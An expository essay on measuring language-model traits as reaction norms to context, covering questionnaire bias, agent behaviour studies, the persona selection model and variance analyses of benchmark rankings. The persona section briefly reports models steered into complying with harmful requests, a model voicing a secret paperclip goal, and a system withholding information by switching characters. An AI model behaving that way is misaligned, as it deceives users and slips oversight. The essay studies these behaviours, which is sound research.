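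A biased model's profile depends on which items the questionnaire contains. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual scoring gives θ + (1 − 2p)B, where θ is the model's trait level and B is its response bias. On a five-point scale, a model with θ = 3 and B = 1 therefore scores 4 on forward items alone, which looks anxious, and 2 on reverse items alone, which looks calm. Only a balanced questionnaire, with p = 0.5, gives 3. The same bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable, because scores on items keyed in the same direction rise and fall together. Across 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, including gambling tasks in which the risky choice was sometimes option A and sometimes option B, the share of reversed items correlated −0.95 with how consistent the models' answers appeared, compared with −0.41 in people.

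The proprietary models showed less bias than the open-weight models, averaging 0.23 compared with 0.48 on a scale where the average person scored 0.09. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Size made little difference among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions about that group, but the results from the open-weight models alone are strong evidence against treating a raw questionnaire score as a trait.

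The percentages divide up only the variance between models that comes from traits and response bias, and leave out all other variation in the answers. They also concern differences, so if every model were equally honest, honesty would contribute nothing to them. Response bias is a disposition too, since it was steady within a model on similar tests, but it is a disposition to answer rating scales in a certain way, which nobody was trying to measure.

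The results are weak evidence of how models behave when they write code, advise a patient or negotiate. An item such as "I like to go to parties" has no clear meaning for something without a body, and the gambling tasks also required a choice between labelled options. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. To find out whether they do, researchers have to vary the situation or watch what models do in it.

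### Changing the situation

*PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same Big Five questionnaire with and without an imagined scenario. Each scenario told the model to imagine itself in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or after one of six life events, such as a marriage or losing a job. Comparing a model's scores with and without a scenario is less exposed to response bias than comparing different models, because a bias that stays the same cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the scenario changes the bias, some bias remains in the difference unless the items are balanced.

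After an imagined divorce, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion fell by 10.3, on scales with a maximum of 60. Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points after an imagined marriage or new relationship. The software around a model made an even bigger difference. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points in some everyday settings when the model was used directly, but by nearly 20 in several settings when it answered through AutoGen, a framework for building agents.

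Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Yu and colleagues describe drops of more than 12 points in two of Claude Sonnet 4's scores after an imagined divorce, yet their table gives an average change of 0.071 for that model and event. Scenarios do shift the answers of several models, but comparisons of the size of these shifts between models, and with people, are unreliable. It is also unclear what the shifts mean. A model that reports more worry after an imagined divorce has given a sensible answer for the character it was told to play, but this doesn't show whether it would then give worse advice about a spreadsheet.

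Harry and colleagues varied the user's state of mind instead and found much less change. They put 127 questions about opinions and personal dilemmas to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each question came either alone or with a description of one of six kinds of user, such as a distressed person seeking reassurance or a driven person seeking results. Adding any description changed the replies by about 21 per cent on a measure of similarity in meaning, but the choice of description made little difference. Harry and colleagues call the models "state-blind". That label is stronger than the evidence supports, because the difference between descriptions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054) and a measure of overall meaning could miss a kinder tone.

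They also tested three reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning. Given identical replies, one raised its scores by 0.76 standard deviations when the user was distressed, while another lowered them by 1.12. Their reaction norms for the same trait and change in context therefore slope in opposite directions. A developer who trains a model with one of them may unintentionally pass its slope on to that model.

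Strong reactions to an imagined divorce are consistent with weak reactions to a distressed user. The first set of contexts changes what the model is told about itself, the second changes what it is told about someone else, and the studies measure different traits. A slope describes how one trait changes with one feature of the context, so neither study shows that language models are stable or unstable in general.

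In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) nevertheless tries to give each model a single number for plasticity, called Reactivity. Jeong tested ten small models at temperature 0, keeping each task constant while changing its wording, its setting, its framing as a gain or a loss, or whether an observer was present. Reactivity is the average difference between a model's replies. It ranged from 0.11 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.56 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose post-trained version scored 0.16. Reactivity is the closest of these measurements to a slope, but it has no sign, so a model that becomes more careful when observed can have the same score as one that becomes less careful. The lower score after post-training comes from a single pair of models.

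Jeong also put models under pressure, either by having a user argue against the model's opinion for five turns or by asking a question that rested on a false premise. Gemma 2 9B abandoned its opinion every time but kept 93 per cent of its normal performance when given false premises. Qwen3 8B never changed its opinion but kept only 81 per cent. A tester who used a single trait called "giving way" would therefore rank these two models differently depending on the test. Jeong treats the four axes of *MTI* as largely independent because no correlation between them exceeded 0.42. With nine models, though, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant, so the axes could be substantially related.

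### Changing the model from inside

A tester can also hold the situations constant and alter the network. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, worked from the view of the psychologist David Funder that persons, situations and behaviours can each be understood only in relation to the other two. For "person" they substituted a pattern of activity inside a model with 8 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, and looked for features that distinguished opposite reactions to the same situation. One feature per trait was enough for their experiments. They added it to or subtracted it from the network's activity while the model advised users in everyday situations, and counted how often it recommended the option typical of a person high in the trait:

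| Trait | Feature subtracted | Unaltered | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

At least 94 per cent of the replies stayed coherent and followed the instructions. Prompting the model to adopt the trait worked less evenly. It raised extraversion to 57 per cent but left neuroticism at 22 per cent, and telling the model to be more conscientious slightly lowered its conscientiousness score.

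Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to adding a constant to the network's parameters, so in reaction-norm terms the altered network is a new genotype. The experiment is good evidence that something inside this model affects a family of related choices, at least for extraversion and neuroticism. Because Zhang and colleagues averaged over situations, their results don't establish whether the change raised the whole norm evenly (u_i in Dingemanse's equation) or acted only in some situations (v_i).

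### Watching agents work

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) studied models doing ordinary work, which none of these experiments did. It used records of agents writing software, doing research, using tools and talking with customers. The records covered 27,803 runs by 80 models in 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another language model labelled each of the 947,383 steps as planning, analysing, checking and so on, and a dictionary-based program counted words by category. These two methods produced 318 candidate features of behaviour.

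A feature had to pass three tests to count as a trait. First, it had to be stable for one model within one kind of task, and 179 features were. Second, differences between models had to persist across kinds of task, with an average correlation of at least 0.3, and 118 of those features passed. Third, the feature had to vary enough between models compared with how much it varied between runs of the same model, which left 79. These clustered into six factors. Two describe how agents act, which Zhao and colleagues call planful and deliberate, and four describe how they write: talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. A planful agent states what it will do next at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least planful.

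The trait names can mislead. "Responsible" refers to a style that uses words like "we", "please" and "thanks", and agents that wrote this way succeeded less often at their tasks (a correlation of −0.31). More planful agents succeeded more often (0.38), and newer models were more planful and much less "responsible".

Hardly any of this appeared in the models' self-reports. Correlations between the six factors and Big Five questionnaire scores averaged 0.11 in absolute value. Extraversion and the energetic factor, which should match, correlated at 0.07. Both figures are well below Mischel's 0.30 for people. Response bias in the questionnaires would produce such a gap even if the models had stable traits, so the low correlations fit well with Meyer and colleagues' results.

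Zhao and colleagues conclude that the profile is a property of the model itself. Their data do show consistent differences between models in real work, which the questionnaires could not. But they had already discarded the features that varied in the wrong way. Their equation adds a term for the task, one for the harness and one for the model:

feature = overall mean + task + harness + model + residual

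The model term corresponds to u_i, but no term corresponds to v_i, so the equation assumes that changing the task moves every model by the same amount. About a third of the features that were stable within a task (61 of 179) failed the test of consistency across tasks. Some of these may be behaviours on which the models barely differ. Others may be behaviours on which one model leads in programming and another in customer service. Such crossing norms are properties of the models, just as the six factors are.

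### Characters as the structure of the mapping

Measuring a few of a model's traits can reveal something about the others only if the traits respond to context in related ways. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one way many traits could be linked. On their account, which they credit to several earlier writers, a network learns in pretraining to simulate the many characters in its training text, because predicting what people write requires some model of who is writing. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly interact with that character.

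Stated as a hypothesis about the context-to-behaviour mapping, it says that the context selects or sustains a character and the character organises the behaviour. One way to write this, with p for the character, is

P_W(y | c) = Σ_p P(p | c) · P(y | c, p)

Suppose only two characters are possible. The helpful one gives harmful advice 1 per cent of the time and lies 2 per cent of the time, while the malicious one gives harmful advice 60 per cent of the time and lies 70 per cent of the time. If the context makes the malicious character 2 per cent likely, the model gives harmful advice in about 2 per cent of replies and lies in about 3 per cent. If another context raises that likelihood to 20 per cent, the rates rise to about 13 and 16 per cent, so one hidden change moves both traits. With enough characters, the equation can fit any mapping, so the hypothesis has content only if the characters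 are few or familiar enough for one behaviour to predict others.

Some of the evidence comes from behaviour that makes little sense for a machine but would for a character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why people crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When Claude Opus 4 was given the start of a thought about a secret goal, it completed the thought with making paperclips. That goal is common in stories about dangerous AI, and post-training is unlikely to have rewarded it.

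Evidence from inside networks shows more directly how context works. Marks and colleagues cite research by Chen and others in which the same internal directions for traits such as sycophancy responded to prompts, examples in the context and further training. Lu and others found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters and exists before post-training. Emotional conversations could push a model away from the Assistant's end of this direction, and it then behaved less like an assistant. This supports the idea that a context can sustain a character or weaken it. The hypothesis would also explain why narrow fine-tuning sometimes has broad effects, since training on one bad act would make a generally bad character more likely.

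Other observations fit the hypothesis less easily. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and corrected itself in the next line. Strings of apparent nonsense can make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's failed attempts to portray the Assistant, as an author with a poor grasp of physics would write a physicist badly. The explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but if every behaviour unlike a character's counts as a failed portrayal, no behaviour could count against the hypothesis. Response bias is a useful test case because no coherent character both worries a lot and always keeps calm. The bias was weaker in the proprietary models, which is consistent with limited ability being the cause, but differences in their training could equally explain it.

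### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. The possibilities range from a network that is like an operating system, running the Assistant without aims of its own, to an alien agent that only plays the Assistant and might stop. If the first view is right, someone who fully understood the Assistant could predict the system's behaviour. If the second is right, the Assistant's traits would be a poor guide to behaviour in contexts where the agent had reason to stop playing it.

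They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so neither character lies, but the system still withholds information it could have given. A tester who examined each character separately would find both honest, while one who measured the system's reaction norm for answering questions about recent events would see a sudden drop at the Olympics, whether lying or switching caused it.

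Two experiments show that the Assistant influences some, but not all, of what the network writes outside the Assistant's own turns. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file, much as a base model would. The Assistant's preferences did appear in another test, in which the user's message announced a coin flip that would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, made to continue the user's message, wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. In many variants of this test, its base model split about evenly between the two results. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the extreme view that a post-trained network is still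 only a predictor of text. It could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits affect the other text the network writes.

They also expect that more post-training could weaken the account. Networks that start from random weights have learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, so pursuing a goal doesn't require a character learned in pretraining. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when post-training grew considerably, though they describe that as an impression rather than a measurement.

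### Identity as a state

Harry and Feng reject the assumption that an identity is a fixed attribute. The same person may be formal with colleagues and relaxed with friends, and on their view the situation determines which of several identities is active. They write behaviour as

Y = f(τ, I, X) + ε

where τ is what is stable about a person, I the identity that the context calls up, and X the situation. They are concerned with simulated populations, in which a language model acts out written profiles of people for a survey or a product test. Applied to assistants, the argument would be that "the Assistant" is not one character with one set of traits, and that the coding partner and the confidant are separate states of whatever the weights fix.

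One theorem shows that a simulation built on fixed profiles can't reproduce what is peculiar to one person's response to one context, however detailed the profile or large the model, if neither the profile nor the choice of contexts contains information about that peculiarity. This follows because the output depends only on the profile, the context and random noise. A long interview about how someone behaves at work and at home could supply that information, so the theorem applies best to short demographic profiles. It hardly applies to an assistant, which isn't meant to copy a particular person.

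Their experiment is more relevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the 1,667 Reddit users in three ways. Given a fixed trait, it behaved so consistently that 91 per cent of the variation was between simulated people, compared with about 1 per cent in the real data. Also naming the context reduced this share to 80 per cent, and choosing an identity to suit each context reduced it to 29 per cent. None of the three methods captured what was specific to a person, with correlations of 0.03 or less. In a second test, based on a survey about advertisements for a clinical trial, a fixed profile reproduced the direction of five of the six published effects, but none once a sentence about the advertisement's theme was added. Changing identities reproduced the direction of two.

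These results are evidence against modelling people as fixed profiles, but they don't show that the proposed replacement works. They also give some support to the persona selection model, because a short description in the context kept the model's behaviour nearly constant across situations. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that an imagined divorce lowered GPT-4o-mini's extraversion by 10.3 points when the prompt specified no personality, but by only 3.3 points when the prompt had already made it highly extraverted.

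Identity may therefore be an attribute in some contexts and a state in others, depending on whether anything in the context keeps the character stable. A tester could check this for a given assistant by measuring several traits in each of many ordinary contexts, without telling the model who to be. If one character persists, the reaction norms should be nearly flat, and where they do bend, several traits should change together. If different contexts produce different identities, the traits should form a few distinct profiles, and the average over all contexts might match none of them.

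## Comparing models whose responses to context differ

Public leaderboards usually rank models by a single average score. That works if the same model is better in every context. If a model is better at some tasks and worse at others, its rank depends on how often each task appears in the test, and people whose work has a different mix of tasks may do better with a lower-ranked model. Biologists call it an interaction between genotype and environment when the difference between two genotypes changes with the environment. The genotypes' reaction norms are then not parallel, as with Woltereck's Moritzburg and Borsdorf water fleas. Geneticists have argued for half a century about how to compare two genotypes whose norms cross, and most of that argument also applies to models.

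### Lewontin's argument

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known contribution in a 1974 paper, written during a dispute about intelligence tests. As Oftedal (2005) recounts in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, some people had argued that education could do little to change IQ scores because the scores were highly heritable. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation in a population that is associated with differences in genotype. Lewontin replied that even a trait with a heritability of 1, the maximum, can change completely when the environment changes. Doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism, which would be impossible if highly heritable traits couldn't change.

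Geneticists estimate heritability with the analysis of variance, which splits an individual's deviation from the population mean m into parts:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Y is the individual's trait value. G is the average of everyone with the same genotype, over the environments that happen to be present, and E is the average of everyone in the same environment, over the genotypes that happen to be present. GE is the interaction, the part of the average for that genotype in that environment that doesn't follow from adding the other two terms. The last term, e, is whatever is peculiar to the individual. Lewontin's argument then runs as follows:

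1. G and E are averages, so they depend on which genotypes and environments are present and how common each is.
2. If norms are not parallel, the average difference between two genotypes changes with the mix of environments.
3. If norms cross, a change in the mix can also reverse the order of the genotypes, so no ranking holds everywhere.
4. If norms are parallel, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment and the mix doesn't matter. Geneticists call this additivity, because the effects of genotype and environment simply add up.
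5. Parallel norms are rare.
6. So an analysis of variance usually describes only the population and environments that produced it. In Lewontin's word, it is local.

Most of this is arithmetic, and only the claim that parallel norms are rare needs experimental evidence, which Lewontin admitted was hard to get. His main example comes from data that Dobzhansky and Spassky published in 1944. They took fourth chromosomes from a wild population of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, bred lines with two identical copies of one such chromosome, and measured how well the larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few lines survived poorly at every temperature. In most lines, survival varied a great deal with temperature, much more in some than in others, and the curves crossed. An experimenter who ranked the lines at 21 °C alone would have had some of them in the wrong order for 25.5 °C.

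Reaction norms may cross less often in nature than they do in these flies. Saltz, Bell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* that inbred strains of species that don't normally inbreed can be unusually sensitive to their environment. Flies with two identical copies of a chromosome are inbred for that chromosome.

Lewontin also gave four reasons why researchers so readily assume additivity. Some think it the simplest hypothesis, which he dismissed as a prejudice. Some treat it as a first approximation, but an approximation around a population's average holds only near that average. Some have looked for interaction and found little, although an analysis over a narrow range of environments will usually underestimate the interaction over the whole range. And some assume additivity because it suits the conclusion they want. The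 point about narrow ranges matters most for AI testing, because a benchmark that always uses one prompt format can't reveal that two models respond differently to another format.

Ranking genotypes does not require the additivity he demands. If two norms never cross, one genotype is ahead in every environment and therefore under every mix of environments, even if its lead varies. Additivity is needed only to say how large the lead is without specifying the mix. Even with additivity, heritability depends on the range of environments, because a wider spread adds to the total variation and so lowers the share associated with genotype.

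### Dividing the variance between models and contexts

In *Partitioning the phenotypic and genetic variances of reaction norms*, de Villemereuil and Chevin (2025) build the analysis directly on reaction norms:

V_P = V_Plas + V_Gen + V_Res

V_Gen = V_G + V_GxE

Each term has a counterpart for models and contexts:

| Term | In biology | For models |
|---|---|---|
| V_P | total variance of the trait | variance of all the scores in a test |
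| V_Plas | variance of the average norm across environments | how far the average model's behaviour changes with context |
| V_Gen | variance of the separate norms around the average norm | all differences between models, whether or not they depend on context |
| V_G | variance of the genotypes' overall averages | differences between the models' average scores |
| V_GxE | the rest of V_Gen | differences between models that change with context |
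| V_Res | variance that genotype and environment don't predict | random sampling of replies, and differences between contexts that the tester treats as the same |

Let h_m(c) be the reaction norm of model m and q(c), as before, the share of each context. With two models, everything about their differences depends on d(c) = h_A(c) − h_B(c), and the formulas become short:

V_G = (mean of d)² / 4

V_GxE = (variance of d) / 4

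Both the mean and the variance use the shares q(c) as weights, so a statement that seems to be about the models alone also depends on the context distribution. If the norms are parallel, d is constant and V_GxE is zero.

De Villemereuil and Chevin count the interaction as part of the genetic variance, while others have counted it as part of plasticity. A report that 20 per cent of the variance "is due to the model" could therefore mean V_G or V_Gen, which can differ greatly. The partition also assumes that genotypes and environments are uncorrelated, which holds in a controlled test but not in usage records.

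### A worked comparison

Suppose that two models extract the total from invoices, and that the trait is the error rate. Model A gets 0.10 of typed invoices wrong, 0.20 of scanned ones and 0.60 of handwritten ones. Model B gets 0.30 wrong whatever the kind. (Both models are invented.)

If a test contains equal numbers of each kind, both models average 0.30. The differences d are −0.20, −0.10 and +0.30, which have a mean of 0, so V_G = 0. Their variance is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09)/3 = 0.0467, and a quarter of that gives V_GxE = 0.0117. The table shows what happens to the same two models when the mix changes:

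| Typed / scanned / handwritten | Average, A | Average, B | V_G | V_GxE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal shares | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0117 |
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.0049 | 0.0056 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.0110 | 0.0082 |

One tester could report that the models are equally good, another that A makes about half as many errors as B, and a third that A makes far more errors than B. Each would be right about their own test. The variances alone would not show which model is ahead, even in the last two rows, where V_G is positive, because squaring removes the sign of the difference.

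With equal shares, the choice of model still matters even though V_G = 0, because the interaction makes it possible to reduce errors by using different models for different types of invoice. A company that sent typed and scanned invoices to A and handwritten ones to B would have an error rate of (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30)/3 = 0.20, a third lower than with either model alone.

Lewontin noted that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. In the mix where 80 per cent of invoices are typed, V_Plas equals V_GxE because B's norm is flat, and the predictable variance is 0.0056 + 0.0049 + 0.0056 = 0.0161. If the company stops using B, all differences between models disappear, but the predictable variance rises to 0.0224, which is the variance of A's error rate across the three kinds of invoice.

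V_Res is larger than all of these. Each answer is either right or wrong, so an answer with error probability p has variance p(1 − p). When the models and kinds of invoice have equal shares, this variance averages 0.187, out of a total of 0.21. The choice of model and the kind of invoice together account for only 11 per cent of the variance in single answers. They matter more when a tester averages over many invoices, because averaging shrinks the residual but not a systematic difference between A and B.

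### How often real rankings reverse

When reaction norms cross, the ranking of models can change with context. Three studies from 2026 measured how often this happens in real models by varying the wording of prompts. Their results range from no reversals to a ranking that is close to random.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each instruction given to a judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, and had people confirm that the versions described the same evaluation. They then ranked four models under each version. When the judge graded open-ended replies in everyday conversations, the ranking never changed. When it graded the correctness of answers to questions about a passage, models changed position in 43 per cent of the comparisons between versions. GPT-4o ranged from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from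 first to fourth. The figures for three other tasks were 10, 10 and 40 per cent.

The rankings agreed least on the correctness task, where Kendall's τ was 0.18. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.18 means that about 41 per cent of pairs changed order, compared with an average of 50 per cent for rankings drawn at random.

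The more objective task had the less stable ranking, even though judges' individual scores for correctness on these questions were among the most consistent across wordings in the same study, and scores from the open-ended instruction were among the least. Near ties on the correctness task would explain this, because a tiny change in scores can reorder models that are nearly tied. Larger changes can leave the ranking intact, as when a rewording makes the judge stricter with every model. Since only the judge's instructions varied, the reversals are better evidence about the judge's reaction norm than about those of the four models.

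*MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration by Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), varied the prompts given to the tested models themselves. Fifteen models summarised 850 European Union legal documents under three prompts, ranging from a generic one to one that specified four sections. Some models moved up to 10 places in the ranking on one measure of similarity to a reference summary, and up to 7 on the combined score. Yet the best and worst groups stayed separate under all three prompts. The average τ for the combined score was 0.68, so roughly one pair of models in six changed order.

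The size of the gaps between models explains this pattern. The 15 models' combined scores spanned 0.242, so neighbours were on average about 0.017 apart. A typical model's score moved by 0.034 between its best and worst prompts, about twice that gap. More specific prompts raised scores generally, so part of this movement was common to all the models, but the rest was easily enough to reorder the crowded middle of the table. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers, which their results support.

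They also changed the mix of documents, which is closer to the invoice example. When they ranked all 39 models on public datasets alone, instead of on public and internal datasets together, models moved by an average of 3.5 places for summarising and 4.2 for answering questions. Only six models were in the top ten for answering questions both times. Some of this movement is probably noise, because one internal dataset has just 40 samples. Under the full evaluation, bootstrap tests (which resample the data to estimate uncertainty) could distinguish only 5 per cent of pairs of models with neighbouring ranks for answering questions and 18 per cent for summarising.

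The highest rate of ranking changes comes from *Brittlebench*, in which Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the form of test questions but not the correct answers. They added typing errors, extra spaces, quotation marks or irrelevant framing, or had a model paraphrase the question. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases, though even a swap between two neighbouring models counted as a change. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.87 to 0.91 when the alteration split words or put spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 when it surrounded the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks.

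The models' norms weren't parallel. Averaged over six benchmarks, the most harmful kind of padding lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and about 5 for Qwen3 32B. Which of the study's two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, was more robust depended on the alteration. The worst paraphrase lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4, while the worst padding lowered them by 0.8 and 1.9 points.

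### Generalizability theory

A tester can use the same variance components to plan a better test. Testers use generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for human examiners, to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions would hold under other conditions that they consider equally acceptable. Each type of condition, such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of judge, is called a facet. A G-study estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more wordings, more judges or more repeated runs.

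The theory distinguishes two kinds of error, and the distinction is useful for comparing models. If a strict judge takes a point off every model, the absolute scores are wrong but the differences between models are right. Only a judge who is stricter with some models than with others affects the ranking. For a test that scores models under n_p prompts and n_j judges with n_r runs each, the relative error variance, which affects the ranking, is

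σ²_rel = σ²_mp/n_p + σ²_mj/n_j + σ²_mpj/(n_p·n_j) + σ²_r/(n_p·n_j·n_r)

where σ²_mp is the interaction between model and prompt, σ²_mj the interaction between model and judge, σ²_mpj the interaction among all three, and σ²_r the variance between runs. The absolute error adds the average effects of prompts and judges. Repeating runs reduces only the last term, so any number of repetitions with one prompt and one judge leaves the interactions as large as before.

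Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated data, in which three language models grade 120 written requests using four wordings of the same marking scheme and five runs each. Anyone who checked just one grader with one wording would be reassured, because the typical agreement between its runs was 0.93. But the variance of true differences between the requests was 1.089, and the components that could reorder them added up to 0.386. The reliability of one run from one grader with one wording, for comparisons that should hold across graders and wordings, is therefore

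1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74

Five runs would raise this only to 0.78, while four runs split across two graders and two wordings would raise it to 0.88. These numbers are made up, but by the formula, varying the conditions helps more than repeating them whenever the interactions are larger than the noise between runs.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the theory to real benchmarks. In a test of whether models' replies were safe, the choice among three judges accounted for 44 per cent of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for another 17 per cent. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than half a per cent. The usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than they should have been, both in this test and in another on political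 ideology. Adding test items doesn't solve this, since a lenient judge remains lenient however many replies it scores. When models are compared, a judge's general leniency cancels out, so the 44 per cent is less worrying than the 17 per cent, because disagreement about particular replies can change which model appears safer.

In Messing's study, prompt wording accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge scored against an answer key rather than by a judge. Accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent across four wordings. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on the same benchmark to alterations of the prompt. The two figures are compatible because they are shares of different totals. Messing divides up the uncertainty of an average over many questions, where changes on individual questions largely cancel out.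 Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single right or wrong answers, and their share for the prompt includes random variation between runs because they ran each prompt once. They also used much rougher alterations, such as typing errors, while Messing's wordings all kept the same answer format. Polite rewording is therefore less of a concern for somebody choosing a model by its average score than for somebody who depends on the answer to one question.

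The interaction between models and questions contributed 10.5 per cent of the uncertainty in Messing's MMLU average, more than the 6.7 per cent contributed by the models' average differences. Averaging over questions had already shrunk the interaction but not the average differences, so the interaction must be far larger for single questions. The models therefore differed much more in which questions they got wrong than in how many they got wrong.

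Lewontin's objection also applies to generalizability theory, because the theory is a form of analysis of variance and its results depend on which models, prompts and judges took part. With only three graders, Kishore's 95 per cent interval for the variance in their severity runs from 0.02 to 4.1, which is nearly uninformative. But the theory also requires a tester to say which other conditions a result should hold for. If the three graders are the only ones anyone will ever use, the tester can treat them as fixed. In Kishore's example, the reliability of a design with four wordings, three graders and one run of each combination then rises from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure supports claims only about those three graders.

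A high coefficient also can't show that a score measures the intended trait. Kishore made the simulated graders favour longer answers, and no check of reliability or agreement detected this bias. Response bias in personality questionnaires causes the same problem.

### Replies to Lewontin

The philosopher Neven Sesardic, Lewontin's most persistent critic, defends the analysis of heritability and argues that a local result can still identify a cause. Oftedal agrees, and explains the disagreement with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Pressing a key moves the cursor on a computer screen. The wiring and software are also necessary, but people normally call the key press the cause because it is what changed. Sesardic asks what difference a genotype makes while everything else stays roughly the same, whereas Lewontin asks what happens when background conditions change, as if the computer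 were rewired.

The defenders are right on this point. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, observes that people can know that sugar consumption causes diabetes without having studied it in every environment. Likewise, a company that receives mostly typed invoices can know that replacing B with A would cut its error rate from 30 to 16 per cent. Results for someone else's handwritten archive are irrelevant to its decision. An average over equal shares of typed and handwritten documents could even mislead the company, because the two models would appear equally good.

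The defenders also say that interactions are usually small. According to Egeland, researchers have replicated very few interactions between genes and environments in humans, and those are generally too weak to obscure the average effects. Oftedal replies that Sesardic has no direct evidence of additivity in human behaviour and relies on other people's failure to find interactions, which are hard to detect. Experiments on other species suggest that interactions have no typical size. Saltz and colleagues describe a study of 88 traits in mice. Among the traits with a significant interaction, the interaction explained more than 20 per cent of the variation in about half and much less in the rest. In yeast, about half of the gene products measured showed an interaction in experiments with different sugars or with heat, but fewer than a tenth did in experiments with copper sulphate or different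 growth media.

The evidence from language models is just as mixed. Prompt wording barely affected the average on MMLU and didn't change the best and worst groups in *MÖVE*, but it made the order of four models on the correctness task close to random. There is therefore no good basis for assuming that interactions are small for a new trait.

Sesardic also holds that a result should carry over to conditions close to the original ones, which is sensible as a general rule. Oftedal objects that nobody can tell which human environments are close in the ways that matter, and this is at least as hard to tell for prompts. In *Brittlebench*, putting a prompt in quotation marks disturbed the ranking more than splitting its words apart did, although most people would expect the quoted prompt to be closer to the original.

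Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, criticises analysis of variance (ANOVA) on grounds that apply even when norms are parallel. He imagines three breeds of plant grown with three fertilisers, with no interaction between breed and fertiliser. Average height ranges from 20 to 80 units across the fertilisers but only from 45 to 55 across the breeds, so the analysis attributes 36 times as much variation to fertiliser. Suppose the farmer can afford either to increase the share of plants that get the best fertiliser from a third to 40 per cent, with the rest split equally between the other two, or to switch entirely to the best breed. The fertiliser would add 3 units to average height and the breed would add 5. Relying on the analysis would lead the farmer to the wrong purchase, because it describes existing variation and the farmer needs to know the effect of a particular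 change.

For Northcott, the strength of a cause is always relative to an alternative. If E is the outcome, C₁ the present state of the cause, C₀ the alternative and W the background conditions, its strength is

E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

By the formula, if the invoice types have equal shares and model A is in use, switching to B would leave the error rate at 0.30. Persuading the suppliers who write by hand to type their invoices would reduce it to (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.13. We can calculate both figures from the reaction norms, but no partition of the variance contains them.

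Lewontin also recommended studying norms instead of variances. Northcott thinks norms are the better guide, but adds that a norm holds only for one set of background conditions. For example, an invoice-reading norm measured under one system prompt may not hold under another.

Lewontin was right about claims that go beyond the tested conditions, though his critics are right when a decision concerns only those conditions. Human geneticists have to argue about additivity because they can't measure the reaction norms. People who test language models can measure a model's norms, so they have little reason to assume that effects are or aren't additive.

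### What a comparison of two models should report

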